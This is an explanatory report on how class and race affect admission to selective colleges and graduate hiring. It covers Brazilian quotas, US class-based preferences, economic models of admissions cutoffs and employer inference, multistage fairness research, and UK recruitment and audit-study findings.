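Brazil went much further with a 2012 law that required federal universities to reserve half the places in each degree programme for students from public high schools, and half of those for students from low-income families. The law also set shares by race within the reserved places. Richer Brazilian families tend to use private schools, so public school attendance is a reasonable, if rough, measure of class.

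Otero, Barahona and Dobbin (2021), in *Affirmative Action in Centralized College Admission Systems*, found that the representation of non-white public-school students in the most selective federal programmes rose by 73%. They also estimated that when one more place was reserved, the student who gained it benefited 1.6 times as much as the displaced student lost, measured by the quality of the degree each was attending four years later.

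A state university in Rio de Janeiro had introduced quotas earlier, reserving 45% of its places for Black and low-income students. Machado, Reyes and Riehl (2022), in *The Direct and Spillover Effects of Large-Scale Affirmative Action at an Elite Brazilian University*, found that students who only just got in through the quota earned about 14% more early in their careers. But the earnings of the university's highest-ranked students fell substantially, which the researchers attribute to less learning and less valuable contacts. Studies of displaced applicants miss this loss because it falls on students who were still admitted. The finding also bears on the simulation by Chetty and colleagues, which assumed that an Ivy-Plus education would be worth as much with fewer rich classmates. The changes they simulated are far smaller than a 45% quota, so the effect might be smaller too, but nobody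 has measured it.

### Class preferences in place of racial ones

Brazilian law takes both class and race into account. American colleges may now give a preference for class but not for race, and they disagree about how much racial diversity this can preserve. Class and race overlap. Howell and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic students made up 77% of high school seniors in the most disadvantaged tenth of neighbourhoods and 14% in the least disadvantaged tenth.

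At a selective college, though, most poor applicants may be neither Black nor Hispanic. For example, a college might have 1,000 applicants for 100 places, with 40 poor applicants among the 100 who are Black and 135 among the other 900. If everyone has the same chance, the college admits 10 Black students and about 18 poor ones. If it instead gives poor applicants a very strong preference and admits a quarter of them, the rate for everyone else falls to just under 7%. The college then admits 44 poor students, 26 more than before, but only 14 Black students, an increase of four.

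Supporters of class preferences argue that colleges have not tried hard enough. In the 2023 Supreme Court case, Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed to evidence from Students for Fair Admissions that Harvard could nearly reproduce its racial mix without considering race if it gave disadvantaged applicants half the boost it gave recruited athletes and ended its preferences for children of donors, alumni and staff. In that simulation the Black share of the class still fell from about 14% to 10%, and much of the argument is over whether that is close enough.

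In simulations by Georgetown CEW, a research centre on education and work, several models that considered class and ignored race raised the share of Black and Hispanic students at selective colleges, but all of them lowered the share of Native American and Pacific Islander students. Without considering race, selective colleges could maintain every group's representation only if all of them adopted class preferences and many more people applied, since a preference can help only those who apply. The Landscape researchers similarly argue in their Brookings summary that neither class nor race is an accurate proxy for the other.

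Evidence from actual classes is still limited. Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025) estimated in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* that racial preferences had mattered less at less selective colleges, so any change should be clearest at the most selective ones. Results at those colleges vary. At MIT the Black share of the entering class fell from an average of 13% to 5% in 2024, while at Yale it stayed at 14%. More students also declined to state their race after the ruling, which makes small changes hard to interpret.

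Princeton had been recruiting low-income students for years. In 2025, about a quarter of its entering class qualified for Pell Grants, a record for the university, but the Black share of the class fell from 9% a year earlier to 5%.

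## Can fair admissions lead to fair hiring?

A college that gives weight to disadvantage in admissions presumably wants the students it admits to get good jobs. But employers decide whom to hire, and they may take into account how the college chose its students. In *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018) use a mathematical model to study how much a college can influence employers' decisions through its admissions cutoffs and grades.

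### A college, an exam and an employer

Each student in the model has a level of skill, meaning value to an employer. Skill follows a bell curve within each of two groups, such as better-off and disadvantaged students, and the two curves differ. The college cannot observe skill. It sees an exam score, which is skill plus random noise, and admits everyone whose score reaches a cutoff, which may differ between the groups. Each admitted student then earns a grade, which is also skill plus noise, and the college can make grades more reliable by setting more exams. Attending the college does not change a student's skill.

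The employer sees a graduate's grade and group, and knows that she got in. It also knows the two skill curves and the college's cutoffs. It uses this information to calculate her expected skill, and hires her if that at least equals the cost of employing her. The employer is not prejudiced and uses her group only because it helps to predict her skill. Economists call this statistical discrimination.

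Kannan and colleagues consider two goals for the college. The first is equal opportunity over the whole pipeline, meaning that students with the same skill have the same chance of getting both a place and a job, whatever their group. The second is to give the employer no reason to use group membership, so that it requires the same grade from everyone. Both goals take skill at the time of application as given and do not address unequal preparation, so a college could meet them and still admit few disadvantaged students.

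Suppose that skill has an average of 0 among better-off students and −0.5 among disadvantaged ones, with a variance of 1 in both groups, and that the exam noise also has a variance of 1. As in the model by Garg and colleagues, the best estimate of a student's skill lies between her score and her group's average, in this case exactly halfway:

expected skill = (group average + score) / 2

At a score of 1, the expected skill is 0.5 for a better-off student and 0.25 for a disadvantaged one, because a high score is more likely to be luck when it comes from a group with a lower average. An employer who saw the scores would prefer the better-off student, and the disadvantaged student would need a score of 1.5 to have the same expected skill. So a college that wanted employers to rate its graduates equally would have to require higher scores from disadvantaged applicants, the opposite of an admissions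 preference.

The problem remains if the employer knows only that both students got in. With a cutoff of 1 for everyone, the average skill of admitted students is 0.92 in the better-off group and 0.61 in the disadvantaged group. A cutoff of 1.73 for disadvantaged applicants would make the averages equal, but it would cut their admission rate from 14% to 6%.

### Withholding grades

A college could meet both goals with a single cutoff if its exam measured skill without noise, which no real exam does. It would set the cutoff at the highest skill level that any employer requires, and employers would hire every graduate because admission would prove they had that skill.

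A college with a noisy exam can also meet both goals if it reports no grades and is selective enough. Suppose the employer requires an expected skill of 0.75. If the college's exam cutoff is 1, the employer hires all the better-off graduates and none of the disadvantaged ones. If the cutoff is 1.5, average skill rises to 1.11 among better-off graduates and 0.82 among disadvantaged ones, so the employer hires everyone. Any two students with the same skill then have the same chance of a job, because they had the same chance of admission. But the college admits only 14% of better-off applicants and 8% of disadvantaged ones, so this works only for colleges that can turn most applicants away. Kannan and colleagues point out that some of the top business schools do withhold grades.

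This solution works only if employers have no other information about skill. The ISE survey found that many graduate employers run their own reasoning tests, and a test score has the same effect in the model as a grade.

### When employers see grades

Suppose the college now reports grades with a noise variance of 1, and the employer still requires an expected skill of 0.75. The table shows what the model's formulas give for students whose skill is exactly 1.

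| Student's group | College's cutoff | Grade the employer requires | Chance of admission | Chance of a job if admitted | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 69% | 35% |
| Disadvantaged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Disadvantaged | 0.60 | 1.25 | 66% | 40% | 26% |
| Disadvantaged | 1.69 | 0.50 | 25% | 69% | 17% |

If the college uses the same cutoff for both groups, it treats the students equally but the employer does not. If the college lowers the disadvantaged group's cutoff to 0.6, the employer compensates by requiring a higher grade from that group, and a disadvantaged student's overall chance barely changes. No other cutoff for her group would raise it above 26%. If the college instead raises the cutoff to 1.69, the employer requires the same grade from everyone, but her chance falls to half that of an equally skilled better-off student.

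The two goals conflict. If the employer requires the same grade from both groups, equal opportunity means that equally skilled students must have the same chance of admission, so the college must use a single cutoff. But then a better-off graduate has higher expected skill than a disadvantaged graduate with the same grade, which gives the employer a reason to require different grades. Kannan and colleagues prove that no pair of cutoffs meets both goals when the groups' skill levels have different averages and the same spread.

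They also prove that the college cannot meet even one of the goals when employers with a range of requirements recruit from it. For the goal about group membership, every employer in the range would have to require the same grade from both groups, so expected skill would have to match across groups at every grade in some interval. The rate at which expected skill rises with the grade depends on how spread out skill is among graduates with that grade, so the spreads would have to match too. Repeating the argument shows that the whole distributions of skill would have to be identical. Admission cannot make them identical, because nearly all students with very high skill get in whatever the cutoff, so the original difference between the groups remains among those students.

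Even when admissions rules cannot make hiring exactly fair, they can come close. With cutoffs of 1 and 1.69, an employer who requires an expected skill of 1 would ask for a grade of 1.16 from better-off graduates and 1.19 from disadvantaged ones. Few recruiters could measure that difference. In practice, the obstacle is the 17% in the table, since few colleges would want to hold disadvantaged applicants to a much higher standard.

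With a single employer, equal opportunity alone is possible only when grades are exactly as noisy as the exam. The numbers above meet that condition, and the college could achieve equal opportunity with exam cutoffs of about 1.48 for better-off applicants and 0.16 for disadvantaged ones. The employer would respond by requiring grades of 0.16 from better-off graduates and 1.48 from disadvantaged ones. A student in either group with a skill of 1 would then have a 25% chance of being admitted and hired. Compared with the single cutoff, the disadvantaged student's chance is unchanged and the better-off student's is ten percentage points lower.

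### How real employers reason

These results all assume that the employer knows each graduate's group and uses it. That is plausible for sex, and often for race, but much less so for class. Most employers do not know whether a graduate's parents went to college, and many who ask get few answers. An employer who cannot see the group has to require the same grade from everyone, and a single admissions cutoff then gives equally skilled students equal chances. An admissions preference for disadvantaged applicants would also help them get jobs, because the employer could not respond by requiring higher grades from them. The model therefore shows what could go wrong if recruiters could infer family background from a CV.

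Employers may also reason less carefully than the model assumes. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a study based on fictitious CVs, argues that employers do not fully adjust for how reliable their information is. For example, if a job needs leadership, they rely on their impression of a candidate's leadership even if that impression is unreliable.

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, analyse selection that ignores how reliable each group's records are. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 1 in two equally able groups, but the noise in their records has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 1.5 in the other. If an employer picks the top 10% of all records, it takes 15% of the group with noisy records and only 5% of the group with reliable ones, because noise produces more extreme scores.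 Picking 10% of each group instead raises the average skill of those chosen from 1.10 to 1.27. In the model by Garg and colleagues, where the college discounted noisy records, the group with noisy records lost out instead.

Emelianov and colleagues prove that equal selection rates always improve quality in a single stage if the selector ignores noise. When an employer shortlists candidates this way and then learns their true skill at interview, the effect depends on how many people it interviews. Equal rates on the shortlist improve quality if the employer interviews only slightly more people than it hires, or a very large number, but they can slightly reduce it in between.

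An employer who knows about the noise could give more tests to the group with less reliable records, but that would be unequal in another way. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) shows that if the noise differs between groups, an employer who gives everyone the same number of tests and applies the same decision rule cannot get the same results for both groups.

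### Small gaps that multiply

Unfairness can also build up across stages without anyone drawing inferences about groups. Suppose an employer uses a test, an interview and a final assessment, and qualified disadvantaged candidates pass each one at 85% of the rate of qualified better-off candidates. Each stage would satisfy the four-fifths rule if the rule covered class. But over the three stages, qualified disadvantaged candidates get jobs at 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%, of the rate of qualified better-off candidates.

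Corrections multiply in the same way. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a company that interviews 20 of 100 applicants and hires two. Ninety applicants belong to a majority group and ten to a minority, and the same share of each group is qualified.

| Minority candidates' chance relative to the majority's | Majority interviewed | Minority interviewed | Majority hired, on average | Minority hired, on average |
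|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as high for interviews, equal for hiring | 15 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal for interviews, three times as high for hiring | 18 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Three times as high for interviews, a third as high for hiring | 15 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The average result is the same whichever stage gives the preference, and a bias at one stage can cancel a preference at the other. Bower and colleagues suggest that the public may accept a preference in choosing whom to interview more easily than one in choosing whom to hire. But a later stage cannot always correct unfairness at an earlier one. If a college admits ten qualified disadvantaged students when equal opportunity would have meant forty, an employer who recruits there cannot hire more than ten of them.

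These calculations assume that "qualified" means the same thing at every stage. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, prove that under this assumption, the whole process gives qualified people in both groups the same chance if every stage does. Bower and colleagues explain why this often fails in practice. Suppose that 100 better-off and 100 disadvantaged candidates could all do a job well, but only 80 and 50 of them have a good CV, because fewer disadvantaged candidates had advice on writing one. The employer interviews everyone with a good CV and hires every good candidate it interviews. Each stage is fair by its own definition of "qualified", yet 80% of the capable better-off candidates get the job and only 50% of the capable disadvantaged ones do. A college and an employer are even more likely to use different definitions,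 since the college is predicting grades and the employer is predicting performance at work.

### Fairness at every stage or only at the end

An organisation that controls several stages of selection can require fairness at every stage or only in the final result. Requiring it only in the final result leaves more freedom, for example to let extra people through an early stage, when little is known about them, and choose among them later. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues compared the two policies on three standard datasets. In the worst cases, the share of good candidates among those selected was up to 1.6 times as high when only the final result had to be fair, which would mean, for example, 80% good hires instead of 50%. But this policy sometimes treated groups very differently at earlier stages, which matters to candidates who lose the chance of an interview.

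The researchers found that the conflict is usually smaller than this and depends on when the selector learns a candidate's group. If the selector knows the group from the start, requiring fairness at every stage generally lowers the quality of the candidates selected only slightly. If it learns the group later, a rule that is fair at the end tends to be nearly fair at the earlier stages. These results assume that the selector knows exactly how likely each kind of candidate is to be good, which no college or employer does.

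Jia, Hanasusanto and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data*, drop that assumption and learn a rule from past selections. They give more weight to people who were selected despite a small chance of selection, because these people stand in for similar candidates who were rejected. In their tests on public datasets, the share of good candidates rose by 11.6% and the measure of unfairness fell by 38% compared with the existing policy. The method requires that past decisions depended only on information in the data, and not, for example, on unrecorded letters.

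### What an audit of one stage misses

Some stages of selection judge people against others who passed the previous stage. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a company that hires people into teams and later promotes the best performer in each team. Suppose two equally good graduates have the same chance of being hired, and both are. The company pairs one with a colleague of equal ability. It pairs the other, who is from a poor family, with a much stronger colleague as a mentor, intending to help. The hiring is fair, and each promotion goes to the better performer, but the first graduate has an even chance of promotion and the second has almost none. Grading on a curve could similarly disadvantage college students in stronger classes.

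Dwork and colleagues prove that this kind of unfairness has no upper limit, even with only two stages, and that checking each stage separately will not detect it. They propose giving similar people similar chances of ending up in each kind of team. This requires whoever forms the teams to know roughly how the company will judge people later. It also requires an agreed measure of who is similar to whom, and the lack of one is the main practical objection to individual fairness in general.

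An audit can also miss bias that arises before anyone applies, because advertising platforms decide who sees a job advertisement. In *Sourcing algorithms*, Alexander, Song and colleagues simulated this hidden first stage and found that biased targeting could reduce the diversity of the people hired even when the usual comparison of selection rates looked favourable. For example, if a platform shows an advertisement to all better-off graduates but only to the very strongest disadvantaged ones, the few disadvantaged applicants will succeed at a high rate, and the employer will appear to favour them. The simulations concern race and sex, but the arithmetic is the same for class.

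Real audits face similar limits. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits seven stages of recruitment at Barcelona's public employment agency. It found no candidates aged 55 or over at any stage, so comparing pass rates could not show how the process treated them. The agency also had no data on what employers did with its shortlists. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review, adds that overall parity between men and women in such an audit could hide gaps by age and salary level.

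### Many colleges at once

Most applicants need only one good offer, so fairness at each college matters less to them than their chance of getting in somewhere. The definition of fairness in *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) allows two applicants to have slightly different chances if their qualifications differ slightly. Suppose their chances are 20% and 10% at every college, a gap of 10 percentage points. If both apply to five colleges and the decisions are independent, their chances of at least one offer are 67% and 41%, a gap of 26 points. The gap shrinks again if they send a very large number of applications, but few people do.

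Dwork and Ilvento prove that the problem disappears when everyone already has at least a 50% chance of an offer and any further college also gives everyone at least a 50% chance, so it is a problem of selective colleges. The number of applications matters even more. With a 10% chance at each college, someone like Dana who applies to three has a 27% chance of at least one offer, while a classmate with a private counsellor who applies to ten has a 65% chance.

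Group fairness at each college can also fail to produce group fairness overall. In another of their examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance at each college, while in the other group half have a 50% chance and half are certain to get in. Both groups have the same average chance at each college, but with two colleges, 94% of the first group and 88% of the second get at least one offer. Conversely, two unfair colleges can make a fair system. If one admits 60% of qualified better-off applicants and 40% of qualified disadvantaged ones, and the other does the reverse, 76% of each group get at least one offer.

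Those figures assume that the colleges decide independently and are equally good. Colleges tend to agree about applicants, as Chetty and colleagues found, so applying to several changes people's chances less than the figures suggest. And the biases of the two unfair colleges would not balance out if the one that favoured better-off applicants led to better jobs.

An offer is also of little use to a student who can't afford to accept it. If better-off and disadvantaged applicants each have a 40% chance of admission, but only half of the disadvantaged ones get enough financial aid, their chances of being able to attend are 40% and 20%. Dwork and Ilvento also consider a college that must fill half its class with students who pay full tuition. Suppose it has 100 places, with 50 applicants who can pay and 250 equally able ones who can't. The college must admit everyone who can pay, which leaves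 places for only one in five of the rest. Choosing differently among the 250 wouldn't change these rates, so only more money or a change in the requirement would help.

In *Systemic Fairness* (2023), Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad extend the idea to organisations that keep making decisions over time. They distinguish a firm's own fairness from that of the whole system, and measure both by equal opportunity. Their loan simulation has 1,000 borrowers, half of them from a group that starts with lower odds of repaying, and lenders that differ in how accurately they judge borrowers and how much risk they accept. *Systemic Fairness and College Admissions* (2026) examines the same question for colleges.

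Each college forms its own imperfect estimate of an applicant. *Statistical Discrimination in Stable Matchings* (2022) points out that earlier models of noisy records had a single selector and so a single estimate of each person. If one college overlooks a strong applicant from an unfamiliar school, another may notice her, unless it makes the same mistake.

### Effects on the next generation

The discussion so far has assumed that each group's skill is fixed before anyone applies. Older economic models explain how skill can come to differ between groups. Kannan and colleagues summarize two of them, by Coate and Loury (1993) and Foster and Vohra (1992). In both, the groups start out identical, and each person decides whether to pay for preparation that employers can observe only imperfectly.

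Suppose that preparation costs $15,000 and a good job is worth an extra $50,000. If employers set a low bar, 80% of prepared candidates and 30% of unprepared ones get the job, so preparing is worth $25,000 on average. If employers believe that few members of a group prepare, they set a high bar, and the rates fall to 25% and 5%. Preparing is then worth only $10,000, less than it costs, so members of that group stop preparing, which confirms the employers' belief. Both sides are responding rationally to each other, so the situation persists unless someone intervenes.

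A temporary preference could break this cycle by making preparation worthwhile again. Kannan and colleagues note that the change would be slow, because a new generation has to notice the opportunity and invest long before it looks for work. They describe a model by Hu and Chen (2018) in which a rule applied in a temporary job market eventually leads both groups to invest equally. Ray and colleagues summarize similar labour-market research, in which equal hiring rates make the groups' prospects converge over time, while group-blind hiring lets their reputations diverge.

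The cycle occurs only if employers can tell the groups apart, so it fits class less well than race. It also assumes that the groups start out equal, but poor families may be unable to afford $15,000 for preparation even when it would pay off. Their children would then remain less prepared no matter how fairly employers behaved.

A preference can also backfire if the people it selects then fail. In the loan simulation by Ray and colleagues, a borrower's chance of repaying rises by 0.05 after a success and falls by 0.05 after a failure. Someone with an 80% chance of success therefore gains 0.03 on average from a loan, while someone with a 40% chance loses 0.01. If a failure lowered the chance by twice as much as a success raised it, only people with more than a two-thirds chance of success would benefit on average. Whether a lower cutoff helps therefore depends on the size of the drop after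 a failure, which modellers usually have to assume. Using a two-round lending model, Liu and colleagues (2018) also found that fairness rules could leave a disadvantaged group better or worse off, depending on how loans changed the borrowers. For college admissions, the results of California's top-4% policy suggest that the risk is small.

Employers may also draw the wrong lesson from a preference. *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (2025) models professors who choose doctoral students and understand applicants from one group less well. The students they admit from that group are weaker on average, even though the group may be just as able, and the paper warns that this could reinforce a stereotype. On the other hand, *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues, 2024) examines the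 idea that slightly favouring an under-represented group will encourage more of its members to apply in later years. When several institutions choose from the same pool, each one's preference can enlarge the pool for all of them. An institution that bears the drawbacks of its preference alone may therefore favour the group too little. Whether more people apply depends on whether teenagers hear about the successes, which the models assume they do.

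## How much class advantage appears between graduation and the job offer?

Researchers rarely see employers' records of rejected applicants. Surveys of graduates can show that people from poorer families end up in worse jobs, and the University of Edinburgh's *Social class still dictates graduate job trends* reports that university, subject and degree grade only partly explain why. But these surveys don't show whether employers rejected these graduates or the graduates never applied. Dilnot, Macmillan and Tyler (2025), in *Inequalities in Access to Professional Occupations*, could answer that question because 17 large British employers gave them anonymised records of everyone who had applied.

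### The employers and their applicants

The team approached 59 employers that appeared both in a ranking of top graduate recruiters and in at least one diversity-related list, such as the Social Mobility Employer Index. Of these, 21 signed agreements, and 17 supplied the data used so far. Ten of the 17 are in the public sector, three in accountancy and professional services, and three in law. The accountancy firms accounted for 55% of applicants for graduate jobs, compared with 40% for the public sector and 3% for law.

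Reports of the study give very different totals. Workplace Journal's *Graduates from low socio-economic backgrounds less likely to receive job offers* (2025) gives nearly two million applications, while a summary by Dilnot and colleagues from the same month gives over 250,000 applicants. The technical appendix to the revised June 2025 version shows how the two totals are related.

| Who is counted | Applicants |
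|---|---|
| Everyone in the records received since 2015 | 2,501,427 |
| Applicants from the UK for entry-level jobs, hiring rounds of about 2022 to 2024 | 721,863 |
| Applicants from the UK for entry-level jobs, one round, usually 2023 | 253,653 |
| Those in that round who applied to graduate programmes | 117,043 |
| Those graduate applicants whom the employer either accepted or rejected | 86,960 |

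The main findings about graduates come from the last row. It leaves out about 30,000 people, nearly all of whom withdrew.

The team measured class mainly by the job of the main earner in the applicant's childhood home, sorted into the Social Mobility Commission's professional, intermediate and working-class groups. Sixteen of the 17 employers asked about this in the monitoring section of the application form and did not use the answers to select people. About 20% of their graduate applicants left the question blank or preferred not to say. Only eight employers asked about free school meals, and only seven asked about parents' degrees. All 17 recorded whether applicants had gone to a state or a private school, and about 10% of applicants gave no answer.

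### Who applies and who gets an offer

According to Tyler, working-class graduates make up 24% of the graduates these employers could recruit and 27% of applicants, but receive only 19% of offers. The share of privately educated graduates rises at each stage, from 13% of graduates to 19% of applicants and 23% of offers.

Among applicants whom employers accepted or rejected, those from working-class homes were 32% less likely to get an offer than those from professional homes who applied to the same employer. The chances were low for everyone. At the accountancy firms, 7.0% of applicants from professional homes got an offer, compared with 4.8% of those from working-class homes. People from intermediate backgrounds were less likely to apply than those from professional homes, and those who did apply were 20% less likely to get an offer.

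Withdrawals explain little of this, since working-class applicants were only 3% more likely to withdraw. Macmillan told Times Higher Education that employers are "playing a major role" in graduate outcomes (*Graduate recruiters ‘filter out’ poorer and minority applicants*, 2025).

### What a like-for-like gap compares

A like-for-like gap is the difference in success that remains between applicants with similar recorded qualifications and circumstances. Dilnot and colleagues calculated this gap in steps, using a statistical model that estimates how much each recorded characteristic changes the chance of an offer.

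| Applicants compared | How much less likely working-class applicants were to get an offer |
|---|---|
| Those applying to the same employer | 32% |
| Those who also share region, sex, ethnicity and visa status | Just under 30% |
| Those who also attended the same type of university and studied a similar subject | Just under 20% |
| Those who also applied for the same kind of role in the same region and heard about it in the same way | 18% |

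The 32% and 18% figures are easy to confuse. *7 evidence-based actions to hire untapped talent* (Tyler, 2025), a guide for recruiters, at one point gives the 32% figure for applicants whose CVs "look identical", although it gives the correct 18% further down.

The 18% gap is not between applicants with identical CVs, because the model for all employers leaves out school grades and degree class, which too few employers supplied. According to the technical appendix by Dilnot and colleagues, only seven of the 17 employers recorded which type of university their graduate applicants attended, and a fifth of applicants to those seven gave no answer. The seven include all three accountancy firms, so the university comparison covers much of the sample, but at the other ten a gap between applicants might still reflect their universities. With complete records, the like-for-like gap would probably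 be smaller than 18%.

The accountancy firms kept much better records, including school grades, degree class and the date of each application. For these firms the team could divide the gap of 22 offers per 1,000 applicants among its likely sources.

| Difference between working-class and professional applicants | Share of the gap | Offers per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| School grades | 34% | 7.5 |
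| Type of university | 27% | 5.9 |
| Ethnicity | 15% | 3.3 |
| Date of application | 11% | 2.4 |
| Degree class | 3% | 0.6 |
| Choice of firm and type of work, and other small factors | −28% | −6.1 |
| Unexplained | 38% | 8.4 |

The negative row means that working-class applicants made choices that narrowed the gap. More of them applied to the firm with the highest offer rate, and to audit, where 9.4% of applicants got offers, compared with 4–5% in the firms' other kinds of work.

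The unexplained 8.4 offers amount to a 12% lower chance of an offer, which is a better estimate for similarly qualified applicants than the 18%, at least in accountancy. The explained part of the gap is not necessarily justified. Ethnicity accounts for some of it because working-class applicants are more often Asian or Black, and Asian and Black applicants got fewer offers than white applicants with the same records, for reasons the data do not show.

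The difference in application dates is the easiest of these to fix. Working-class applicants applied two weeks later on average, and the firms had made half their offers by early October of the final year, when they had received only 30% of applications. A university careers office could tell students this at almost no cost.

### Why comparing within universities can hide advantage

Type of university and school grades account for most of the explained gap, and family advantage shapes both. Suppose 1,000 better-off and 1,000 poor graduates are equally able, but a selective university admitted 600 of the better-off group and only 300 of the poor group because its admissions readers rewarded polished essays. An employer makes offers to 10% of that university's graduates and 4% of other graduates, whatever their background.

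Among better-off graduates, 60 from the selective university and 16 from elsewhere get job offers, for a total of 76. Among poor graduates, 30 from the selective university and 28 from elsewhere get offers, for a total of 58. Poor graduates are therefore 24% less likely to get an offer, but the like-for-like gap is zero because the employer treats people from the same university identically.

An employer can also be treating graduates unfairly when the like-for-like gap is zero. If the university held poor applicants to a higher standard, an employer who judged ability accurately would hire a larger share of its poor graduates than of its rich ones. If the university favoured poor applicants, that employer could hire a smaller share of its poor graduates.

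The 32% is therefore the better measure of how unequal the outcome is, while the like-for-like gap is closer to a measure of how the employer treated people. Neither includes people who never went to university or never applied.

Comparing applicants at 18 avoids the university problem, because none of them has been to one yet. The accountancy firms also hire school leavers, and working-class applicants to these programmes were 30% less likely to get an offer than applicants from professional backgrounds. Among applicants with the same A-level grades and maths grade at 16, they were still 23% less likely. Employers seem to add to the gap at this age too, and by more than in graduate hiring, though the estimate comes from only three firms.

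### Online tests and interviews

The team split each employer's hiring process into two stages. In the online stage, employers sift applications and set tests of numerical and verbal reasoning, judgement and behaviour. In the face-to-face stage, they hold interviews, some by video, and run assessment centres with case studies and group exercises.

Working-class applicants were 9% less likely than similar applicants from professional backgrounds to pass the online stage, and 9% less likely to pass the face-to-face stage. Together, these gaps leave working-class applicants about 17% less likely to get an offer (0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.83), which accounts for nearly all of the 18% gap in offers.

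The pattern was different for Black applicants, who were 37% less likely than similar white applicants to pass the online stage but only 5% less likely to pass the face-to-face stage. Compared with similar white applicants from professional families, white working-class applicants were 18% less likely to get an offer, and ethnic-minority applicants from professional families were 22% less likely. Working-class applicants from ethnic minorities were 37% less likely, close to the 36% expected if the class and ethnicity effects were independent.

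Snobbery is unlikely to explain the half of the class gap that arises online, since the software that marks a numerical reasoning test has no information about the jobs of candidates' parents. Candidates may differ in the skills tested or in how much they have practised, and those whose parents took such tests may know what to expect. Few employers set explicit academic requirements, and only about a quarter of graduate, internship and school-leaver applicants were screened on grades. Still, graduates of the Russell Group, a set of 24 research-intensive universities, made up 50% of graduate applicants and 70% of those with offers.

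Employers have some control over the class gap in online tests. One employer checks the mix of candidates after each test and, where necessary, changes the pass mark for everyone, but never sets it below a minimum standard. Its pool of candidates does not become less diverse at this stage. Changing the pass mark can help because the class gap is wider on some tests than on others, so an employer can lower the mark on a test where the gap is wide and the score matters little for the job.

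### Fewer jobs and wider gaps

The gap grew as jobs became scarcer. Among similar applicants, the working-class disadvantage rose from 16% in 2023 to 21% in 2024, and the private-school advantage rose from about 7% to about 20%. Dilnot and colleagues attribute this to record competition for places, which fits earlier research on recessions. A one-year change could have other causes, such as employers' growing preference for Russell Group graduates, although comparing similar applicants should remove most of that effect. Working-class applicants were also 9% more likely to withdraw in 2024, so the earlier finding that withdrawals hardly matter may no longer hold.

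Class advantage also enters earlier, through internships. Students usually apply for these in their second year, and privately educated students made up 27% of applicants, twice their share of all graduates. In 2023 they did no better than state-educated applicants, so their large share of places came from the number who applied. By 2024 they were also 15% more likely to get an internship offer than similar state-school applicants. One employer offered graduate jobs to 80% of its interns.

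These employers had all shown some commitment to diversity and agreed to let outsiders examine their records. Dilnot and colleagues suspect that gaps are wider at other employers, which is plausible but untested.

### Sailing, polo and law firms

Recruitment records show that working-class applicants do worse, but not whether an employer would have treated the same person differently if she had come from a richer family. An audit study can show this, but only for the signals of class it changes. For *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, Rivera and Tilcsik (2016) sent invented CVs to 316 offices of large law firms in 14 American cities, applying for summer jobs that often lead to permanent ones. Every fictional applicant was near the top of the class at a respectable second-tier law school.

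Only minor details varied, and ABA Journal's *Like polo and sailing?* lists them. The higher-class applicant was on the college sailing team, enjoyed polo and classical music, and mentored first-year students. The lower-class applicant ran track, played casual soccer, liked country music, and mentored first-generation students. Both had won an athletics award, but the lower-class applicant's was for athletes on financial aid. If Dana went to law school and listed her work with other first-generation students, she would be sending one of the lower-class signals.

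The 316 applications produced 22 interview invitations. The rates below assume that each of the four invented applicants applied to a quarter of the offices.

| Applicant | Invitations | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-class man | 13 | 16% |
| Lower-class woman | 5 | 6% |
| Higher-class woman | 3 | 4% |
| Lower-class man | 1 | 1% |

The gap between the two men is far too large to be chance. A privileged background brought the women no visible benefit in the audit, but a difference of only two invitations does not establish that it harms women.

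Rivera and Tilcsik then asked 210 lawyers to rate the same CVs and interviewed 20 lawyers with hiring experience. Lawyers saw higher-class applicants of both sexes as a better fit with the firm's culture and clients, and thought lower-class applicants were better suited to government or public service. But they described the lower-class woman as "hungry" and doubted that the higher-class woman would stay. Some suspected that she was looking for a husband or would leave to raise children.

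Rivera had heard similar reasoning in earlier interviews with 120 people who hire for elite American investment banks, law firms and consultancies. *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012) reports that more than half of them ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at interview. Fit often meant sharing the interviewer's leisure interests, experiences and manner. Interviewers seldom thought of this as class bias, but the people they expected to enjoy working late with tended to have had childhoods like their own.

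The audit used strong class signals, and few working-class applicants compete with someone who lists polo on a résumé. It shows that these firms responded to class in 2016 or earlier, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap in real hiring comes from such signals.

### Caste and the last interview

*Making the Elite* (Shukla, 2024) finds that nearly 90% of the caste gap in hiring from an elite Indian college arose at the final interview. It uses recruitment records from American and European multinational companies, covering more than 1,000 jobs. Employers read applications, set a written aptitude test, watched candidates debate in groups and then held personal interviews. Students from disadvantaged castes did as well as others in the first three rounds. The interviews had no technical content and covered family background, neighbourhood and "cultural fit".

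Shukla's explanation is that employers learn little about caste in the early rounds. Among educated urban Indians, surnames, skin colour and accents are unreliable clues, so an employer learns a candidate's caste mainly by asking about home. The gap appears once employers have this information, as the model by Kannan and colleagues would predict.

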